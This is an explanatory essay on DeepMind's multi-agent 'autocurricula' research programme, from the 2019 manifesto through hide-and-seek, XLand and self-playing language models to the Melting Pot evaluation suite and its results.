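# The 2019 Autocurricula Manifesto and DeepMind's Multi-Agent Research Programme

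## What did the 2019 manifesto claim, and how is an autocurriculum supposed to work?

An autocurriculum is a sequence of challenges that interacting learners create for one another as they adapt. Joel Leibo, Edward Hughes, Marc Lanctot and Thore Graepel, researchers at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, introduced the term in March 2019 in *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction*, subtitled a manifesto for multi-agent intelligence research. They hypothesized that competition and cooperation keep producing new problems, and that solving those problems produces new abilities. Intelligence may have developed this way in nature, and might do so in machines. DeepMind's later work on the subject includes Melting Pot (2021), a test suite for the social behaviour of artificial agents, and Concordia (2023), a software library for simulating societies in which a large language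 model generates what the simulated people say and do.

### Terms from reinforcement learning and game theory

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error, guided by rewards. In the standard picture, set out in Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an agent observes an environment and picks actions. Its policy is the rule that turns its observations into an action, and a reward is a number that scores the result. The agent learns by changing its policy to increase the expected total reward.

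Multi-agent reinforcement learning puts several such learners into one shared environment. The result of one agent's action depends on what the others do at the same moment, and therefore on their policies. Because those policies change while the others are learning, each agent faces a changing environment even though the rules of the game stay fixed, and the manifesto's whole argument rests on this.

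The remaining terms come from game theory. A policy is a best response if no other policy would earn more against the other players' current policies. When every player's policy is a best response to the rest, the players are at a Nash equilibrium, so none of them can gain by changing policy alone. In rock-paper-scissors, the only equilibrium is for both players to pick each move a third of the time.

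An equilibrium can be bad for everyone. In the version of the Prisoner's Dilemma that Murphy uses, the two players lose 1 each if both cooperate and 3 each if both defect. Mutual defection is still the only equilibrium, because each player does better by defecting whatever the other does. This is the simplest social dilemma, a situation in which each individual gains by acting selfishly but everyone is worse off if all do.

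### The problem problem

Leibo and colleagues begin with a board game for one player, who places black stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points and tries to surround as much territory as possible. The best solution is to line the edge of the board with stones, and a player who has found it has nothing left to learn. Adding a second player, who answers each black stone with a white one, stops the black territory from spreading and turns the game into Go, which has occupied millions of people over thousands of years.

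The 2019 manifesto follows earlier writers in defining intelligence as the ability to adapt to a diverse set of complex environments. On that definition, an agent that learns alone can become only as intelligent as its environments require, and the only way to raise that limit is to supply more and harder environments. AI laboratories had been doing this by hand, building three-dimensional worlds in which agents navigated mazes, foraged over rough ground or took memory tests adapted from psychology. Each new world takes a lot of work to build, as a video game does. The manifesto calls this the "problem problem", the engineering problem of making enough interesting environments for AI research.

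Leibo and colleagues suggest that organisms themselves, rather than engineers, supplied evolution with problems, since one species' innovation becomes part of the environment to which others must adapt. For example, early photosynthesising organisms put most of the oxygen into the atmosphere, and the many organisms that depend on oxygen could evolve only after that. Human societies likewise keep changing their own rules, and their members have to adapt or fall behind.

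The Go example comes first, but it supports only part of this argument. It shows that adding one opponent can enormously increase how far an agent can improve. But the rules of Go are fixed, and the manifesto itself describes the game's space of strategies as huge but finite. Go is therefore no evidence for the stronger claim in the oxygen example, that interaction can go on creating new kinds of problem.

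### How one agent's change becomes another's lesson

The mechanism begins with the difference between choosing a strategy and carrying it out. In a textbook game, cooperating or defecting is a single move, but in a simulated world with space and time, an agent has only elementary actions such as stepping forward or turning left. It must learn to string many of these together to guard a pasture, for example. The manifesto calls the high-level decision a strategic choice and the learned behaviour that carries it out an implementation policy, and an agent has to learn both at once.

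Suppose two players, Row and Column, are in a game where two of Column's strategies earn the same amount as long as Row plays strategy A. Column has no reason to prefer either one. If Row switches to strategy B, one of them earns more than the other, and Column has a reason to learn how to carry it out. Leibo and colleagues call such an event a challenge, which they define as a change in the value of a policy relative to the alternatives. Once Column has learned its reply, Row's best response may have changed too, giving Row something to learn in turn. Machine-learning researchers were already training agents on planned sequences of tasks, which they call curricula. An autocurriculum is a sequence that arises from the players' responses to each other, without a planner.

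A challenge can be an opportunity as well as a threat. Prey that evolve a defence make an old hunting method less effective, but an animal that drifts to an uninhabited island may find that foraging habits that were useless on the crowded mainland now work. In *Automatic Curricula in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, the abstract of a conference talk, Graepel (2020) restated the idea more simply, saying that for each learning agent, the evolving behaviour of the others is an environment that keeps posing new tasks.

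This bears on an old problem in reinforcement learning. An agent that always does what has worked best so far may never discover anything better, so it must sometimes try actions that look inferior. The usual remedies make it do so deliberately. In one of the simplest that Murphy describes, the agent usually takes its best-known action but takes a random one with some small probability, such as one in ten. In the manifesto's account, this deliberate trade-off is unnecessary because an agent that greedily follows its current best guess still ends up in unfamiliar situations as other agents keep making that guess out of date. The authors call this exploration by exploitation and expect it to push learners out of local optima, which are solutions that are better than any small variation on them but worse than some solutions further away.

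This part of the argument has a gap. A changed environment gives an agent a reason to look for something new, but it does not ensure that small improvements on the old best response will lead to the new one. Leibo and colleagues concede that complex useful behaviour almost never appears spontaneously, and that it is far less likely to when several agents must find a joint solution.

The gap between the players' skills matters too. In *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, another DeepMind paper co-authored by Graepel, Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) explain why agents learn little from lopsided contests. If the learner is far stronger than its opponent, a small change of policy barely alters its chance of winning, so the training algorithm has little signal to follow. Self-play, which trains an agent against current or past copies of itself, largely avoids this because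 the opponent improves along with the learner, but outside self-play nothing guarantees an even match.

### Exogenous and endogenous challenges

The manifesto applies these ideas well beyond software. It uses the term "adaptive unit" for anything that evolves or learns, whether a species, a learning agent or a society. Units can be made of smaller units, as an animal is made of cells and a community is made of people. The manifesto even credits achievements such as symphonies and moon landings to communities or civilisations instead of individuals.

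This nesting creates two kinds of challenge. The glossary defines an exogenous challenge as "a challenge arising from competition between adaptive units at the same hierarchical level", and an endogenous challenge as "a challenge arising from miscoordination or competition between an adaptive unit's component subunits". A chess player whose rival takes up a new opening faces an exogenous challenge. Cancer is an endogenous challenge to the body, since some of its cells go back to growing for their own short-term benefit. An insect colony faces an endogenous challenge when its workers start to reproduce.

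Leibo and colleagues call a challenge "endogenous" only when it comes from conflict or miscoordination inside a unit, and they call rivalry between peers exogenous. Summaries of the paper often use the term more broadly, saying that "endogenous challenges" drive innovation when they mean that the system makes its own problems, but the system generates both kinds. The label depends on the unit being considered. When two fishers race for the same shoal, each faces an exogenous challenge from the other, while their village, which lives off the fishery, faces an endogenous one. A unit without parts can face only exogenous challenges.

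The manifesto cites, as an example of exogenous challenge in human evolution, the theory that our ancestors became clever largely in order to manipulate one another. On this theory, having cleverer companions made it worth being cleverer still, until anatomy limited brain size. Competition between groups can also affect behavior within them. Ant colonies compete with other colonies, and those with better internal order are more likely to win, so an exogenous challenge to the group tends to align its members' interests.

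### Why rivalry can go round in circles

Rivals may not keep setting each other new problems. According to the manifesto, players in a game with few strategies should approach a Nash equilibrium, where they stop learning because nobody has a reason to change. In rock-paper-scissors, the players may never settle. One learns to beat rock with paper, the other responds with scissors, the first responds with rock, and the cycle repeats. Each change is an improvement against the current opponent, but the players make no overall progress.

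Balduzzi and colleagues state the condition for progress exactly for two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. A game is transitive if every agent *v* has a rating *f(v)* and its result against any agent *w* is *f(v) − f(w)*. If each new agent beats the one before it, the ratings rise and the newest agent beats all its predecessors. In a cyclic game, an agent's results against all possible opponents average out to zero, so wins against some come with losses against others. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that every game in this class is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part, and they observe that few games are purely one or the other. Cycles often arise where players move simultaneously or hide information, as in poker or the video game StarCraft. An autocurriculum's progress therefore depends a good deal on the game, and a long run of victories over the latest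 opponent is weak evidence of growing ability.

Forgetting can bring cycles back even in games that allow progress. If an agent forgets how to beat an old style of play, that style can start winning again. Leibo and colleagues write that successful self-play systems therefore generally train against a large and varied stock of earlier policies as well as the newest one. Some forgetting does no harm. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, took up certain chess openings during training and later dropped them, presumably because it had found better ones. Leibo and colleagues write that in games as large as these, self-play "really does seem to be able to continually generate novel innovations".

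### Social dilemmas and the no-free-lunch claim

Conflict inside a group produces a different kind of sequence. In a shared pasture or fishery from which it is hard to exclude anyone, whatever one person takes is lost to the rest. If each person gains more from taking extra than they lose from their share of the damage, everyone takes more until the resource is ruined. One person's restraint is too small to matter, so no individual innovation can solve the problem. The group needs an institution, a system of rules, norms or beliefs that changes what individuals gain from their choices, such as a custom of punishing those who overgraze. Leibo and colleagues count institutions as innovations made by the group.

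Somebody then has to maintain the institution. *When Punishment Pays* summarises the usual argument that people who contribute but never punish should do better than those who also punish, because punishing lowers their own payoff. Punishers then become rarer, and cooperation declines. The manifesto generalises this second-order free-rider problem. A higher institution may solve the second-order dilemma, but someone must maintain that institution too, and the problem repeats at each higher level. The manifesto calls this the "no-free-lunch" property of social dilemmas and predicts that it will produce endogenous challenges that grow in scope and complexity.

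An invented example shows the pattern. Four players hold 10 tokens each and may put them into a pot. A banker doubles the pot and divides it equally among all four, whether they contributed or not. If all contribute, each gets 20. If one player holds back, the other three put in 30, the banker pays out 60, and everyone receives 15. The free rider, who still has the original 10, ends with 25. A contribution of 10 returns only 5 to the player who makes it, whatever the others do, so each player is better off keeping the tokens. If all four keep them, each ends with 10.

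Now the group imposes a 9-token fine on anyone who does not contribute. A lone free rider ends with 16 tokens instead of 25, less than the 20 from contributing, so contributing is the better choice. But someone has to watch for free riders, which costs 12 tokens in total. If the four players split the bill equally, each ends with 17, compared with 10 if there were no rule. If one player pays the whole bill, that player ends with 8, which is worse than having no rule. If three pay 4 each, they end with 16 while the fourth keeps 20, so each player would rather the others paid. A fine for not paying towards the monitoring would help, but someone would have to collect that fine too.

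The arithmetic shows a dilemma recurring, but with less to gain from free-riding. A player gained 5 tokens by holding back from the pot, but gains only 3 by leaving the other three players to pay for monitoring, and would gain even less if monitoring were cheaper. An autocurriculum of ever larger challenges requires each new dilemma to be serious enough to call for a new institution. Several evolutionary models suggest that a new dilemma need not be that serious, and the manifesto responds to each of them.

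Some of these models assume that contributing requires a sacrifice every time, whereas punishing takes little effort once most people behave, since there is hardly anyone to punish. Leibo and colleagues reply that someone must still keep watch. This may take little effort for farmland, but the political economist Elinor Ostrom found in field studies that it takes a lot for many other shared resources.

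The manifesto's reply to *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare* (Boyd, Gintis and Bowles, 2010) is weaker. In that paper's model, group members signal that they are willing to punish, and punish only if enough others have signalled too. The total cost of punishing one free rider falls as the number of punishers rises. The manifesto objects that such models ignore the cost of coordination, but this one includes a signalling cost for every punisher, which in the main calculations is one and a half times the cost of cooperating. The objection would be sound if it were limited to the upkeep of the more elaborate arrangements by which real communities make punishment legitimate, which the model leaves out.

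In the model's simulated groups of 18 unrelated members, punishers never take over completely. If they become common enough to spread, they settle into a stable mixture with non-punishers, some of whom enjoy the cooperation without helping to enforce it. Second-order free riding thus persists, as the manifesto would predict, but it does not destroy cooperation or force the group to invent a further institution. The population still does better on average than one without punishers.

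In *Indirect reciprocity can stabilize cooperation without the second-order free rider problem*, Panchanathan and Boyd (2004) link reputations across activities. Someone who shirks a common task loses the help of neighbours in private matters. Refusing help saves the neighbours effort, so punishing the shirker takes no sacrifice. Leibo and colleagues answer that a community must then assign reputations and pass them on, which requires yet another institution, and that cheats will look for ways to inflate their standing.

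They grant that these models may account for some cooperation, especially where monitoring is easy. *Evolution of prosocial punishment in unstructured and structured populations* presents a stronger case against the no-free-lunch claim, listing group selection, voluntary participation and spatial structure among the conditions under which models have solved both free-rider problems at once. The claim is best read as a conjecture about real institutions. The manifesto's open questions include whether anyone can formalise it and what experiments could refute it.

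### Why humans accumulate innovations

Leibo and colleagues say autocurricula may not generate enough diversity to solve the problem problem. They may cycle, with learners gaining and losing the same skills over and over. Other animals also have rivals and social dilemmas, yet no other ape has accumulated innovations as humans have. Leibo and colleagues attribute the difference to humans' exceptionally long cultural memory, which lets a society keep old solutions and build on them. A stock of old opponents plays roughly the same role in self-play.

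The manifesto outlines two feedback loops through which an autocurriculum might work. In the cumulative culture loop, a growing population competes for limited resources, creating exogenous challenges that prompt individuals to innovate. People copy one another well, so a useful innovation spreads and allows the population to grow again. A larger population is also less likely to lose a skill by accident, such as when its only master craftsman dies. The loop can continue until the population reaches an environmental limit that no innovation can overcome.

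The self-domestication loop concerns order within the group. As a group grows, there are more opportunities to break norms, including by violent aggression, particularly among young men. Small-scale societies often punished such aggression with death, and over many generations this made aggressive temperaments rarer, much as breeding may have turned wolves into dogs. Calmer people could tolerate strangers, which may have allowed communication and eventually language to develop. Better communication made it easier to coordinate punishment and tell others who deserved it, so institutions could accumulate.

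If this account is right, social interaction creates the pressure to innovate, but accumulating innovations depends on memory and faithful copying, so putting many agents together would not be enough to produce machines that keep getting cleverer. The two loops are hypotheses that Leibo and colleagues assembled from existing work in anthropology and evolutionary biology, and the manifesto reports no new experiment. It claims only that multi-agent systems "sometimes" generate such curricula, and that the challenges "may" become more complex "under certain conditions". It calls a research programme that copies only individual abilities, such as attention, memory and planning, "likely incomplete", and leaves open how the two loops might be started in a computer.

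## Have agents that train against one another gone on inventing new skills?

Agents that train against one another have invented several rounds of new skills in a row, but in the clearest experiments they eventually stopped. The best-known of these experiments came from OpenAI, a rival of DeepMind, whose researchers adopted the manifesto's new term, "autocurricula", six months after it appeared. In *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues trained teams of agents to play hide-and-seek.

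### Hide-and-seek

One to three hiders face one to three seekers in a simulated arena with walls, rooms, two ramps and three to nine movable boxes. Agents can grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that locked an object can unlock it. A round lasts 240 steps, and the seekers cannot move for the first 40% of them. After that, the hiders earn 1 point at each step if no seeker can see any of them and lose 1 point otherwise. The seekers' rewards are the reverse. Agents get no reward for touching a box or a ramp.

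At first the hiders ran and the seekers chased them. After about 25 million rounds the hiders began pushing boxes together and locking them to make shelters. The seekers needed another 75 million rounds to learn to climb in over a ramp. Within 10 million more, the hiders learned to drag the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them there before building. The researchers expected the sequence to stop there, but by 380 million rounds the seekers had learned to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb onto it and ride it to the shelter. The hiders then learned to lock every box before they built.

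This is very close to the mechanism in the manifesto, because each team's success gave the other a reason to learn something that would not have helped it before. The seekers had no use for a ramp until the hiders had a shelter, and the hiders had no reason to lock the ramp away until the seekers could use it.

The sequence also depended on how people had designed the environment. When Baker and colleagues varied the layout less from round to round, fewer strategies appeared. Changing the locking rule or the minimum number of long boxes could greatly increase the training required. The box-riding that surprised the researchers relied on a quirk of the simulator, which lets an agent push itself along while standing on a box it is holding. The researchers accept that the range of strategies in this environment is "inherently bounded" and expect no more than the six they saw.

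"Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula" also compared competition with curiosity. In the simplest form of curiosity, a program counts how often the agent has been in each situation and rewards it for reaching rare ones. When the count covered only the positions of the boxes, the agent moved them a lot. When it also covered rotation and speed, or the other agents, the boxes moved much less. Curiosity worked best when a person had picked out the features that mattered, which competition didn't require. The comparison is rough, though, because it measures how far things moved and not whether the movement was useful.

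The skills agents learned in hide-and-seek did not carry over well to new tasks. The researchers retrained the hide-and-seek agents on five tasks, alongside agents trained by curiosity and agents starting from scratch. The hide-and-seek agents did slightly better than both on two tasks that tested memory and navigation and one that required placing boxes on marked sites. They did slightly worse than the curiosity-trained agents at counting hidden boxes. In the fifth task, building a shelter around a cylinder, they learned slightly more slowly than agents starting from scratch, even though they had learned to build shelters in hide-and-seek. Baker and colleagues suspect that the network had learned its skills in a tangled form that was hard to reuse.

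### Crowding as a reason to explore

An earlier DeepMind experiment tested what the manifesto calls exploration by exploitation. In *Malthusian Reinforcement Learning*, Leibo, Perolat and colleagues (2018) spread agents over many copies of one simulated world, called islands. The agents belonged to species, and all members of a species shared one neural network. When a species earned more reward on an island, a larger share of its members went there in later rounds. The total number of agents stayed the same, so when the population of one island grew, the population elsewhere shrank.

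A species sends a share *μ(i)* of its members to island *i*, and after each round the algorithm adjusts the shares to increase the sum over all islands of *μ(i)[φ(i) − η log μ(i)]*, where *φ(i)* is the average reward per member on the island. The second term, weighted by *η*, keeps a few members on the poorer islands. Islands with higher rewards draw more members, and a policy that worked on an empty island may fail once the island is crowded.

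In the first game, each agent is a clam larva that swims until it chooses to settle. A shell then grows around it and filters food, which is its reward. Settling at once brings a steady supply of food, but richer feeding sites lie out of sight, more than ten steps away. An agent learning alone never finds them, because it misses out on food with every step it swims, so it learns to settle sooner and sooner. A curiosity reward led it to the rich sites only occasionally. In a crowd, shells that touch get no reward, so agents do better by swimming away from the others, and some reach the rich sites. When the researchers tested these agents alone, the agents swam straight to those sites.

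A further comparison separates the effect of crowding from that of a changing population. With a fixed 32 agents per island, learners still discovered the rich sites, though apparently less reliably, and they eventually went back to settling immediately. Crowding was therefore enough for the discovery, but the changing population seems to have made it last. The other agents gave learners a reason to leave home, but the designers had put the rich sites on the map. The result is good evidence that rivals can push a learner out of a local optimum, but a single discovery is little evidence about whether they can do so repeatedly.

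The second game tested specialisation. Agents eat two kinds of shrub, and they earn more for each shrub in an unbroken run of one kind. Each kind suppresses the growth of the other, so an agent that eats only one helps those that eat the other. Four species of 240 agents each earned more, both per head and in total, than one species of 960. A single species has to fit both diets into one network and learn when to use each, while separate species can drift into different roles, though the game's rules already contained both roles.

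### XLand

A larger DeepMind project varied the tasks as well as the opponents. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) introduced XLand, which generates three-dimensional worlds for up to three players. It lays out the terrain and objects, then gives each player a goal made of simple conditions, such as holding a purple sphere while near a yellow one. A player earns 1 point for every step on which its goal is met, and a round lasts 900 steps. Players cannot see one another's goals.

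Most random tasks are too easy or too hard to teach anything, so the training system filters them. It accepts a task only if the agent rarely scores highly on it but reliably beats a player who acts at random, and that random player does badly. A second process trains several agents side by side, copies the better ones and adjusts the filter's thresholds. The researchers ran this for five generations. Each new generation began by imitating the previous generation's best agent, which also joined the pool of opponents and partners.

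The researchers tested the agents on tasks held out of training. The best agent earned some reward on 91% of them after two generations and on 95% after five, and the rest were tasks that even a human could not complete. Over the same period, its median score, measured against a fixed set of earlier agents, rose from 79% to 112%, and its tenth-percentile score, which reflects its weakest tasks, rose from 23% to 82%. It could also play versions of hide-and-seek and capture the flag that it had not seen in training. It still failed some hand-designed tasks, including one that required several ramps and another that required luring a follower onto a particular floor.

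The measured gains came largely from the choice of tasks. Removing the task filter cut the tenth-percentile score by about 65%, while removing the process that copied and adjusted agents cut it by about 20%. It is harder to establish how much the opponents contributed, because all the agents in these comparisons had a varied pool of them. The fifth generation outperformed a fourth generation that trained for just as long, but it had both a better agent to imitate and a new opponent, so the comparison does not show how much each contributed.

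XLand was also a weak form of autocurriculum, because its agents trained only with finished agents from earlier generations, which were not learning in response to them. Stooke and colleagues took 13 snapshots of the final agent during its training and had them play hide-and-seek against one another. Hiding and seeking improved by turns, much as they would in an arms race, even though the snapshots had never trained together and hide-and-seek was not among the training games. The researchers attribute the improvement to skills learned on other tasks, so this pattern can arise without agents learning in response to one another.

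### The programme's own verdict

The strongest evidence that agents can keep learning by training against one another comes from games with fixed rules. Self-play took AlphaZero and earlier programs for Go and backgammon to the highest level. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, needed more varied opponents than copies of itself. It trained against several pools of opponents, often called a league, each of which forced it to learn to handle particular strategies. It came to rival champion players, but StarCraft II was the only game it learned.

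Leibo and four co-authors reviewed this record in *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* (Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues, 2024) and concluded that multi-agent algorithms "still fail at compounding innovation". They use the term to mean progress in which each new skill changes the agents' experience in a way that enables the next skill.

Their reasons differ for each mechanism. Learning among many agents usually ends in an equilibrium or a cycle, as the manifesto had warned. In two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, the range of good strategies shrinks as the players improve, until only a few remain, which beat one another in a cycle. Crowding makes agents look for unused resources, but they often still can't reach outcomes that require cooperation. Imitation spreads existing skills, and can even reduce innovation because copying takes less effort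 than inventing.

Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues propose combining the mechanisms. Agents would compete for resources and engage in arms races, but they would also form lasting relationships, learn from one another and belong to groups that shape their members' incentives. Language would let agents store and recombine what they learned. Designers could build in some parts, such as curiosity or a module for imitation, and leave others to emerge. The authors cite the evolution of multicellular life and of human culture as precedents, but note that in the first, members of a group tend to become simpler as the group becomes more tightly organised, which may reduce the supply of new behaviour.

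The paper retreats considerably from the idea that competition and cooperation alone would keep producing new problems, but it keeps the central hypothesis and attributes the failures to missing ingredients. That explanation is plausible, since human culture did combine all of these ingredients, but the paper reports no experiment that combines them. Until someone runs one, it is hard to tell whether the approach is incomplete or does not work.

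### Generated worlds and human text

One possible remedy for the cap on hide-and-seek is to create new environments instead of relying on rival agents to make an old one harder. Rui Wang, Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and Kenneth Stanley did this in January 2019, two months before the manifesto, with a system called POET. It evolves a population of environments together with the agents that try to solve them. This addresses the problem problem directly, and later researchers developed the idea in several ways.

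*Open-Ended Multi-Agent Autocurricula via Visual Inspection of Policies with Multi-Modal LLMs* (Pantè, Fanti and Capobianco, 2026) reviews this line of work. Unsupervised environment design, which Michael Dennis and colleagues introduced in 2020 and Minqi Jiang and others extended, looks for environments where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible performance or seems to have the most to learn. OMNI-EPIC, from Clune and colleagues, uses a language model to write new environments in code and judge which would be interesting. Pantè and colleagues point out that POET needs a lot of computation and has no clear way to apply what its agents learn to unfamiliar tasks. OMNI-EPIC works only with simulators that let a program rewrite their environments.

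XLand's 65% supports this approach, although it measures a filter on generated tasks, and co-players were present throughout. Generation and competition can also work together, since an XLand task consists of a world, a set of goals and the other players. But Momennejad and Raileanu (2026), in *A Compositional Framework for Open-ended Intelligence*, argue that systems such as POET and XLand learn to handle variation within only one family of environments. In their view, an agent can repeat a skill in a similar situation but seldom breaks it into parts that it could recombine in a very different one. Raileanu also co-wrote the XLand paper. The criticism also fits the hide-and-seek agents, which could build shelters but gained nothing from that skill when the task changed slightly.

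Language models pose a more basic challenge to the manifesto's claim about training. They acquired broad abilities by learning to predict human-written text, with no society of agents and no simulated world. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues reply that the text is the product of human competition, cooperation and culture, so the models are learning from the results of an autocurriculum that has already run. They add that a fixed body of text may limit what a model can learn. For example, a model trained on everything known before the double-slit experiment, which helped lead to quantum physics, could not have predicted the result.

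Useful human data is limited. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) describes expert-made data as scarce and expensive, and observes that human feedback teaches a model less once it is as good as the people judging it. But new data does not necessarily have to come from other agents. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, describes FunSearch, in which a language model proposes programs, an automatic evaluator scores them and the best ones guide the next proposals. FunSearch found new mathematical constructions for the cap set problem, which asks how many points one can choose without any three lying on a line. It went beyond its training text with the help of a reliable checker and a population of competing programs, without a population of learning agents.

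### Language models that set their own problems

Since 2025, researchers have combined the two approaches by starting from a pretrained model and letting it make its own exercises. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), a language model looks at some earlier examples, then writes a short program and an input for it. A computer runs the program to get the output, and rejects programs that are invalid or unsafe or that give inconsistent results. The model then has to predict the output, find an input that would produce a given output, or reconstruct the program from examples of what it does. The "zero" means that the model trains without human-made exercises, though it has already learned from human text.

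In R-Zero, a similar system that Chen and colleagues describe, one copy of a model, the Challenger, learns to pose problems that another copy, the Solver, can only just manage. As the Solver improves, the Challenger must find harder problems. This fits the manifesto's definition of an autocurriculum well, because each learner's progress changes what the other has to do. The survey reports that such methods work remarkably well where a program can check the answers, as in coding and formal proofs.

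Self-play systems also break down easily. Pu and colleagues, whose 2026 study the survey summarises, found that self-play depends on controlling which problems enter training and on tying the reward to something outside the model. If either control fails, training normally collapses. Dineen and colleagues found a less obvious failure, in which the problem-setter settles on a narrow range of problems that earn it a reward and the solver runs out of new things to learn. This is the old problem of agents settling into an equilibrium, now occurring in text and code. As a possible remedy, Creus Castanyer and colleagues train several groups of models that test one another, much as the game-playing agent AlphaStar trained against several pools of opponents.

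Chen and colleagues conclude that a loop with no outside information degrades, but that nobody needs to build one. No one yet knows how little outside information is enough. The manifesto's account of cumulative culture emphasised remembering and copying solutions. For language models, finding a reliable way to identify correct solutions is equally pressing.

The word "autocurriculum" has come to cover systems in which agents do not set one another problems. The July 2026 paper by Pantè and colleagues, despite its title, is an example. A team of agents fights StarCraft battles against the game's built-in opponent, while a second model watches a video of the team and picks its next battle from a fixed list. After 16 such battles and further practice on three unfamiliar maps, teams won 84%, 76% and 53% of their games on those maps, compared with 0%, 59% and 49% when the battles were chosen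 at random. The video clearly helped on the first map, where teams trained by a version of the same method without video also won no games. But the second model chooses from a list that people wrote, and the built-in opponent does not learn, so the agents never face new problems created by an improving opponent.

Large teams of agents that divide up a task are a different case. In OpenAI's work on the Navier-Stokes problem in September 2026, people set the question and the agents shared the work. Agents in such a team may check and correct one another, and dividing the work may be very productive, but the process becomes an autocurriculum only if one agent's progress changes what the others have to learn, and they adapt in turn.

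## What does Melting Pot test, and what has it shown?

Melting Pot tests whether agents that have trained together can also deal with unfamiliar agents. In an autocurriculum, agents create learning challenges for one another because each one's behaviour is part of the others' environment. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, used the same fact to create tests with little effort.

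A fair test has to include something the learner has not seen. Researchers in image recognition can hold back some of their labelled pictures, but in reinforcement learning a new test usually means building a new environment, which is the problem problem again. With several agents, researchers can create a new situation without building a new environment by replacing the other players on a familiar map, and they can train the replacements with reinforcement learning.

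### The protocol

The 2021 paper summarises the design as "Substrate + Background Population = Scenario". The substrate is the rules and physical layout of a simulated world, without the agents in it. The agents being tested are the focal population, and the background population is made up of bots unfamiliar to them. Researchers may train the focal agents on the substrate by any method, but those agents never meet the bots before the test and do not train further during it.

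In the paper's example, a maker of self-driving cars cannot know whether its cars will be a small minority on the road or most of the traffic. Scenarios therefore mix focal agents and bots in different proportions. In resident mode, the focal agents are the majority and must keep cooperating with each other despite a few unfamiliar bots. In visitor mode, the bots are the majority, and the focal agents have to work out the bots' conventions and follow them.

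In universalization mode, copies of a single focal policy fill every place, with no bots, which shows what would happen if everyone behaved that way. An agent that leaves all the work to others, or one that specializes in a single job, may do well as a visitor and fail badly here. In a game about running chemical reactions, one group of agents did well in training and in the other tests but badly in this one, because some of them had learned jobs that earned rewards only if others did the rest.

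To make a bot, a designer decides how it should behave and then chooses rewards that will teach it that behaviour. For more complicated behaviour, the designer trains the bot to pursue several simple goals and writes a short script that switches between them. One bot, for example, cleans a river only while other players are cleaning it. Bots train alongside a variety of others, including some likely to resemble the agents they will meet in the test. The researchers then run each candidate for 10 to 30 rounds with other bots and reject any that do not behave as intended.

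This saves a lot of labour, but the strangers behave only as a designer imagines a free rider or a loyal partner would. The scenarios also take place in small two-dimensional grid worlds, where an agent usually sees 11 by 11 squares and cannot talk. Leibo and colleagues want agents that can cope with unfamiliar individuals "who may well be human", but no humans play in the scenarios, so a high score is direct evidence only of how well an agent deals with these bots.

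### Clean Up and the score

Clean Up, one of the best-known substrates, is a social dilemma for seven players. Players earn 1 point for each apple they collect. The apples grow in an orchard beside a river that gets steadily dirtier. They grow more slowly as pollution builds up, and stop growing once it reaches a certain level. Players can clean the river, but only from close by, so they have to leave the orchard and earn nothing while they do it. Each player would therefore rather pick apples while someone else cleans. Players can also zap one another, which removes the target from the game for 50 steps.

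*Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) lists nine Clean Up scenarios, which can pose quite different social problems with the same river and orchard. In one, the focal agents visit a population of altruists, and in another, free riders visit the focal agents. Some bots take turns cleaning, and others clean only if the focal agents do their part.

The score is the average reward of the focal players only, rescaled so that the worst agent tested gets 0 and the best gets 1. Suppose five focal players share a game of Clean Up with two bots, whose rewards don't count. The focal players earn 10, 12, 8, 14 and 6, an average of 10. If the worst agent averages 2 in this scenario and the best averages 18, the score is (10 − 2) / (18 − 2) = 0.5.

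### The 2021 experiment

The first release had 21 substrates and about 85 scenarios. Leibo and colleagues used it to test three learning algorithms. A3C was a well-established general method, V-MPO was a newer one that had done very well on single-agent tests, and OPRE was designed for games with several agents. On each substrate, they trained a separate agent for each player position, for a billion steps each. Except in the purely competitive games, they also trained a prosocial version of each algorithm, in which each agent learned to maximise the group's average reward instead of its own.

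V-MPO had the highest average score. The prosocial agents mostly did worse than their selfish counterparts. In two coordination games, Stag Hunt and Bach or Stravinsky, prosocial A3C and OPRE agents did about as well in training as the selfish versions, but scored close to random play when they met unfamiliar agents. They had practised only with cooperators, so defectors could exploit them. Shared rewards also make learning harder, because an agent cannot easily tell whose action earned the reward and receives it even when it does nothing.

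Clean Up was the exception, where only prosocial agents did significantly better than chance. Leibo and colleagues conclude that a good all-round agent must be able to balance selfishness and generosity depending on who it is playing with. Bots also earned more, on average, when their visitors were prosocial, but the main score does not include this benefit.

In the two Collaborative Cooking games, players prepare dishes together in a cramped kitchen. No agent scored above random play in either game, even in training.

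To estimate the best possible result, the researchers also trained A3C agents, called "exploiters", directly on each test scenario. The exploiters sometimes scored lower than agents that had never seen the scenario. In the rock-paper-scissors game and a team game called King of the Hill, the bots were too strong for a beginner to learn much from, whereas agents trained by self-play had learned more gradually against evenly matched opponents. This is modest evidence for the manifesto's view that agents learn well from rivals that are also improving. In Clean Up and one of the orchard games, the exploiters failed because they pursued only their own reward where success required cooperation. A score of 1 can therefore be well short of the best possible play.

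### Melting Pot 2.0

*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) describes the second version, which has more than 50 substrates and 250 scenarios. This version also lets players have different roles. For example, some can prefer red berries and others green.

Agapiou and colleagues give a fuller case for the approach. They argue that human perception, memory and planning are unremarkable for a mammal of our size, and that humans stand out for social abilities such as persuasion, teaching, reciprocity and building institutions. They conclude that researchers who want human-like AI should reverse-engineer these abilities. They also hope that simulated societies will let researchers see the social effects of a technology early in its development. The test results do not directly test either argument, because a scenario measures how much reward an agent gets, not whether it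 gets it in a human way.

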